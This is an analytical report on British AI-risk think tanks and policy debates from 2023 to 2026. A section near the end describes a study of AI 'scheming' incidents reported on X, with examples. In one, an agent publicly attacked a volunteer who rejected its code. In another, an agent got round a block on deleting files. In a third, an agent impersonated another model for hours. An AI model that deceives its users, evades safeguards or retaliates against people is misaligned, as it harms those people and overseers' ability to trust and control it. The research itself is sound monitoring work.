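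The other two had ties to the technology industry. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's joint representative for the AI Safety Summit, had co-founded an investment firm that took money from two founders of DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, led a Montreal institute that had received about $10 million from Google since 2016. The Citizens blamed both effective altruism and big technology companies for the government's agenda, but the evidence about Clifford and Bengio concerns their ties to industry, not effective altruism.

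The Taskforce's first progress report said all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. Byline Times asked what this meant in practice, but the department did not respond. The investigation establishes connections that deserved a public explanation, but it does not show that any of the four changed a decision to suit a donor or company.

### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

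The Citizens objected most strongly to the subject of the AI Safety Summit, which the government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The group accused the organisers of focusing on "a far-off apocalypse" while AI was already entrenching discrimination and spreading disinformation, and said that large companies benefited from the distraction.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, gives this objection a theoretical basis. It accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but objects to a method that multiplies the probability of an outcome by its value. If the future could hold ten quadrillion people, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would count as saving ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. By this method, no reform of welfare algorithms could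 compete, however badly people needed it.

Loi and colleagues add that the probabilities are personal judgements about events without precedent, so the result is falsely precise. They also think the method neglects indirect routes to disaster. For instance, human rights violations could weaken a democracy, which might then fail to deal with a threat to its survival. In their view, supporters of the method cannot treat present harms as comparable in importance without abandoning the method. They cite the UK's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems follow human goals, as a sign of where the resources are going. They do not discuss CLTR.

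The argument applies to CLTR only to the extent that CLTR reasons this way. *Future Proof* repeated Ord's estimate of existential risk, but it justified much of its programme by the harm Covid-19 did to people alive now. Someone who gave no extra weight to distant generations could accept most of its proposals on biosecurity and emergency planning.

Whittlestone partly agreed with the critics. Before the summit she told TIME that, as someone who had mostly worked on extreme risks, she was "almost worrying that that's gone too far". She thought British policymakers were paying too little attention to inequality, disinformation, the effect of AI on democracy and the concentration of power. She had encouraged officials to involve experts in AI ethics around the summit. She acknowledged that there were sometimes trade-offs between addressing present and future harms, but argued that many of the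 remedies were the same, including oversight and closer scrutiny of technology companies. She wanted the summit to go beyond voluntary commitments, which she called "pinky promises from companies".

Her remarks are the best evidence that the agenda had become unbalanced, because she was head of AI policy at CLTR, which wanted more attention for extreme risks. They also suggest that CLTR did not control the agenda, or at least that she would have chosen a broader one. Her position was consistent with CLTR's way of thinking, since effective altruists favour neglected problems, and when ministers take up one problem, another may become neglected.

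The government's list of summit participants included three of the five organisations, CLTR, GovAI and Ada. The Citizens had expected a closed-door meeting of mostly industry representatives. Ada's presence shows that people concerned with present harms were not entirely excluded, but it does not show that they had a say in the agenda.

That is all the evidence for displacement. Proving it would require an example of work on discrimination or disinformation that officials dropped or refused to fund in favour of work on extreme risks, and The Citizens identified none. Ada's own position also complicates the charge, because in 2023 it argued that existential risks and well-documented harms would probably require the same institutional capabilities. If that is right, money for a body that tests and regulates AI could serve both purposes, provided the body's remit covers both.

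### Who chose the values

The most searching criticism came from inside the field. *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Cremer, a former FHI researcher, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER, called the dominant outlook in the study of existential risk the "techno-utopian approach". In 2022, Jones and Klemperer summarised this approach as a combination of three ideas: that humanity could create post-human beings with better lives than ours, that ethics aims to maximise total happiness, and that possible future lives are worth no less than present ones.

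On this outlook, a disaster that kills millions matters far less than a failure to fill the universe with happy beings. Jones and Klemperer report that Cremer and Kemp think this outlook has skewed research towards speeding up some technologies, when researchers might have asked whether to prevent them or put them under democratic control. Cremer and Kemp traced the outlook mainly to Bostrom, and found versions of it in the work of Ord and of Karnofsky, who led a major funder.

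Cremer told Jones and Klemperer that effective altruists often overlook the politics in their own work because they see themselves as acting for everyone. She also anticipated their usual defence, saying the movement is so diverse that they can always point to a member who does not hold the view under attack. She thought it more useful to ask who distributes the money and how extreme their beliefs are.

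Jones and Klemperer applied that test to Labour for the Long Term. They found that two-thirds of its advisory board belonged to the effective altruism community, and that the group had given £30,000 to the office of Wes Streeting, then shadow health secretary. The group would say only that its money came from private individuals. It denied being an effective altruist organisation, and later told Tiratelli that it did not align itself with longtermism either. Jones and Klemperer were not hostile to its policies, and called its briefings lucid and well researched. Two of its proposals, new biosecurity institutions and keeping AI out of nuclear weapons systems, also appear in *Future Proof*, and Kemp spoke at the group's launch. Jones and Klemperer were worried because Labour is a democratic party, whereas influence in effective altruism increasingly depends on money.

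CLTR is unelected, but so is every other think tank, including Ada and the Institute for Public Policy Research. Ministers decide what to do with a think tank's advice, and they rejected or ignored several of CLTR's main proposals. The charge has more force when a disputed value judgement enters policy as a technical adjustment. The clearest example is CLTR's proposal to remove pure time preference from the Treasury's discount rate. Many philosophers would defend this change, but it is an ethical choice about how much the living owe to their descendants, and few voters would notice if officials made it in a manual on appraising public spending.

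Cremer and Kemp complain that a small group with unusual views has decided who should speak for future people and how much present voters should give up for them. A longtermist can answer that future people have no vote, so a system that consults only present voters is already biased against them. That is a fair point about the limits of elections, but it does not settle either question.

CLTR's funding is at least more transparent than Labour for the Long Term's. Its largest known donors publish their grants, so anyone can see who they are and what else they support. The exception is a private foundation that gave CLTR over £1 million. The EA Forum's account of the 2022 annual report describes the foundation's interests, including impact investing and grants for poorer countries, but does not name it.

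## How the organisations' AI policies came to differ, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 CLTR, GovAI and CSER were still writing about AI together. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July, had about two dozen authors, including Anderljung of GovAI, Whittlestone of CLTR and Shahar Avin of CSER. It argued that frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, and that companies struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use. It called for safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report, and a way to enforce both, possibly through licences. These demands went well beyond the AI proposals in *Future Proof*.

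In August CLTR published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a guide for policymakers, with the security research centre of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Whittlestone and Avin were again among the authors. The guide traced risks through the life of an AI system, from design and training to first use and slow spread through society. It recommended that the government deal with each risk as near to its source as possible, for example by ruling out autonomous AI agents in functions such as the power supply and the nuclear deterrent, and by considering licensing and liability for developers.

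The guide did not rank present harms against future ones. Janjeva and colleagues observed that a risk for one community may already be a harm for another, and they wanted officials to learn from people whom AI had harmed. CLTR published this position three months before the Bletchley summit, whose critics accused the organisers of ignoring such people.

### The end of FHI

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to FHI, from 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising money, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff contracts.

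Much of FHI's policy work had already moved to the independent GovAI and, with Nelson, to CLTR. Ord went to another Oxford group, the AI Governance Initiative, and Bostrom set up a small non-profit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. No single body replaced FHI, and CSER became the only one of the original five still inside a university.

### Harms, tools and audiences

The four remaining organisations all want the government to do more about AI, but they have different priorities.

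| Organisation | Harms it puts first | Tools it favours | Whom it tries to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLTR | Large-scale misuse, accidents and loss of control | Emergency powers, incident reporting, exercises | Ministers and officials |
| GovAI | Security threats from general-purpose AI | A regulator for the most advanced developers | Governments, AI companies and researchers |
| CSER | Failures that spread through critical systems | Better foresight, international agreements | Academics and officials |
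| Ada | Harms to people now, with larger risks alongside | Legal rights, redress, duties on developers | Government, on the public's behalf |

In July 2025, GovAI staff proposed that Britain create a flexible regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). It would work from principles, which usually means the law sets the aims and leaves companies some choice about how to meet them. They also called for safeguards against AI tools for designing biological agents, and for updated law on copyright, discrimination and AI agents. They acknowledged that Britain has less leverage over AI companies than the United States and a smaller market than the European Union.

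According to Ritchie and colleagues' history of British policy, officials and parliamentary committees mostly discussed bias, privacy and transparency from 2016 to 2022, and repeatedly decided that existing regulators could cope. The complaint that extreme risks crowd out present harms therefore cannot explain why campaigners against discrimination got no AI law in those years, when they had the government's attention.

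The Ada Lovelace Institute agrees with GovAI that the law must apply to developers. In 2023 it pointed out that many regulators can act only when somebody sells or uses a product. If the fault lies in the general-purpose model the product is built on, responsibility may fall on a small business that bought the product and cannot fix the model. But the institute was wary of "frontier" as a legal category, because the term is hard to define and its meaning will change. It wanted reporting duties to cover all powerful general-purpose models available in Britain.

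Ada also wanted public money for consumer groups, trade unions and organisations representing vulnerable people, so that they could afford to take part in making the rules.

### Incident reporting

Aviation and medicine have long had systems for reporting accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them. CLTR, Ada and researchers at GovAI have all supported similar systems for AI, but for different purposes.

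CLTR published its proposal for an AI incident reporting system in 2024. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane noted that news outlets had recorded over 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, while the British government had no up-to-date picture of them. Shaffer Shane told the Guardian that this gap left the government "blind to the incidents that are emerging from AI's use". A reporting system would show officials how AI was failing in practice, help them respond quickly to a major incident, and give early warning of larger harms. The venture capital investor Ekaterina Almasque supported the idea because investors want certainty, according to Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*.

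Shaffer Shane wanted the government to start by reporting failures in its own use of AI, such as wrongly stopped benefits or misgraded exams. The government would then ask regulators where the worst gaps were and build a team to investigate incidents, perhaps with a trial database. The proposal also covered misuse of AI to develop biological weapons, but its first step addressed the everyday harms that CLTR's critics care about most.

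The Ada Lovelace Institute had made related proposals a year earlier. It wanted a national public record of AI harms and failures, and compulsory reports from developers, including notice when they began training a large new model. It also proposed an ombudsman, which would have helped people with complaints and collected information about incidents. Ada stressed that an ombudsman can take the individual's side, whereas a regulator has to balance different interests. CLTR's system would have sent reports to a government body and "possibly" to the public. This would have better informed officials, but would not in itself have helped the person who lost their benefits.

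Two aims of incident reporting, learning from mistakes and holding companies to account, can conflict. Wei and Heim, both affiliated with GovAI and the research organisation RAND, compared reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems do both well (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 2026). People will not volunteer their mistakes to a body that may fine them. The American aviation regulator therefore has the space agency NASA run its voluntary reporting scheme. NASA has no power over airlines and can promise anonymity.

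On this evidence, Britain would probably need at least two systems, one like CLTR's for learning and one like Ada's for redress and enforcement. Wei and Heim also warn that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could damage their own reputations. A government department that promotes AI in public services would have the same reason to avoid collecting reports of AI failures there. This objection applies to CLTR's plan, which would have put the new team in the technology department.

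By November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. Reporting was already common in other industries and widely supported by researchers, so the overlap between the British proposals does not show that one group took the idea from another.

### Powers for an AI emergency

On 30 September 2025, during the Labour Party's annual conference, CLTR published *Preparing for AI security incidents*, which made compulsory reporting part of a larger plan. In it Shaffer Shane, by then CLTR's director of AI policy, made 34 proposals for the government's long-delayed AI bill. In an emergency, ministers would be able to demand information from AI companies and restrict public access to their models. Shaffer Shane told TIME that without such powers, officials might pull levers and find "that they're not really attached to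 anything".

The plan used the structure of the government's Biological Security Strategy. Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises its four aims as anticipating threats, preventing them, preparing for an incident and responding to one. Leading AI companies would take part in regular exercises. CLTR also wanted a national AI security strategy that would make clear who was responsible for what.

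TIME presented the plan as an alternative to regulating AI models, and Shaffer Shane said it assumed that companies would release more dangerous models than one would want. That assumption made the proposals easier for a government that wanted American investment and good relations with Washington to accept. It also meant that the most important powers would take effect only after something had gone wrong. Restricting access to a model, for instance, would do little if people had already downloaded it.

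CLTR still supported regulation, however. Its plan included risk management by companies before any emergency. A March 2026 copy of its AI page, preserved as Longterm Wiki's *AI*, still lists support for frontier AI regulation first among its focus areas. CLTR and GovAI therefore differ more in emphasis than in principle.

A year after CLTR's report, the government sought some powers over AI companies by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones had tried to do so earlier. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that Clement-Jones wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and any data centres that threatened national security.

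The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim was to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and later regulations and consultation would settle the details. Smith (2026) was more critical in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. A developer, even one based abroad, could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier to an essential service in Britain, for example if a British energy company used its model.

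Like CLTR's plan, the amendment would give the government a way to get information from AI companies. It goes further in one respect, by letting ministers order tests before an emergency. But published accounts of it do not mention CLTR's central proposal, a power to restrict access to a model during a crisis. Clement-Jones's amendment was closer to that proposal. No known source shows that CLTR's report influenced either amendment, and growing concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks would be enough to explain both.

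Smith used GovAI's research to argue against the new clause. GovAI had found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union. Smith blamed regulation and feared that more of it would cut Britain off from the best models. Delays do cause harm, including to people defending computer systems. But Britain had no law on frontier AI, so the 7 per cent probably reflects other laws or the companies' commercial decisions. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

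### Counting incidents on X

In February 2026, without waiting for the government to set up a reporting system, CLTR announced a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory" to look for cases of AI systems acting against human intentions. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), the first large study, followed soon afterwards. It searched for signs of scheming, which it defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users do not share.

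The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X, dated between October 2025 and March 2026. Each mentioned AI along with words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap AI model discarded plainly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, meaning that scheming or something related was a more likely explanation than an ordinary error. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

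The monthly number rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming does not by itself explain the rise.

In the most serious case, an AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used piece of free software, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer who rejected it. Another agent, blocked from deleting files, found a different way to delete them. A third failed to start the Claude model its user had asked for and pretended to be that model for seven hours. The study shows that behaviour that researchers had mainly seen in experiments also happens in ordinary use.

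The 698 incidents counted by Shaffer Shane and colleagues include both scheming and "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction. About three-quarters got the minimum score of 5, only one got 8 and none got 9. Some of the worst damage, including deleted databases, may have come from agents that misunderstood their instructions. Screenshots can also be faked, although the scoring was meant to filter out doubtful ones.

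The rise is also hard to interpret. Companies released several new agents during those months, so more people may have been using them for riskier work. Users may have become better at documenting what went wrong. To know whether AI systems had become more likely to scheme, the researchers would need to know how often the systems had the opportunity, and only the companies have that data. Many X users are programmers and AI enthusiasts, and posts there contain little information about AI in hospitals or benefit offices.

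To check Claude's scoring, two experts scored 52 of the posts themselves. Claude agreed with their joint view slightly more than they had agreed with each other, which is reassuring about consistency. But some of the incidents involved Claude itself, and 52 posts are too few to rule out bias in how it judged those incidents.

The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund paid for developing the observatory and drafting the paper. Government money makes CLTR less dependent on Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, but it gives CLTR a reason to avoid offending a body it should be able to criticise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend that AI safety institutes and others invest in more monitoring of this kind, which could mean more funding for CLTR. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, is a former CLTR director, though there is no evidence that she was involved in the grant.

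The researchers disclosed the funding and described the study's weaknesses at length. The recommendation is reasonable. Whether CLTR is still independent of the institute will be easier to judge when it has reason to criticise the institute's work.

### The dispute over an AI law

By late 2026 the government had still not introduced a general AI bill. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one, and for a new regulator, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, had received over 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. Its report cited uses of AI such as sexualised deepfakes, prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities, and facial recognition in public places.

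The committee wanted to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to risk. It objected that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even when those organisations cannot prevent the harm. Ada had made nearly the same argument in 2023 and also called for better routes to redress. The committee's summary does not credit its proposals to Ada or any of the other organisations.

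The government's response was due by 14 November. On 1 December, with no response published, ten campaigners and experts wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) asked for duties on everyone who develops or uses AI, bans on technologies incompatible with human rights, and an independent regulator. It also asked Britain to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to allow no exemptions that would weaken people's protection.

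The signatories came from groups including Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and the Public Law Project. Nobody signed for CLTR, GovAI, CSER or Ada. One signatory, Gina Neff, works at the University of Cambridge, but at a different centre from CSER. The absences do not prove disagreement, since organisations have many reasons for not signing joint letters, and Ada's earlier proposals have much in common with this one.

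GovAI and the human rights committee both want a new regulator, but GovAI wants it to monitor the few companies that develop the most advanced AI, while the committee wants it to protect people from discrimination, intrusion and unfair decisions wherever organisations use AI. The emergency powers CLTR proposes would be compatible with either regulator. Going by Ada's argument about shared institutions, a single law could cover all three proposals, but ministers would still have to decide which to act on first.

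In October the government put security first, adding powers over AI companies to the cyber bill while the Joint Committee on Human Rights was still waiting for its answer. The committee had already observed that the government's important steps on AI risk were mainly in national security. This is better evidence for the critics' charge of displacement than anything from the 2023 summit, but it is not conclusive, because the cyber bill was already in Parliament and easy to amend, whereas a law on human rights and AI would need its own bill.
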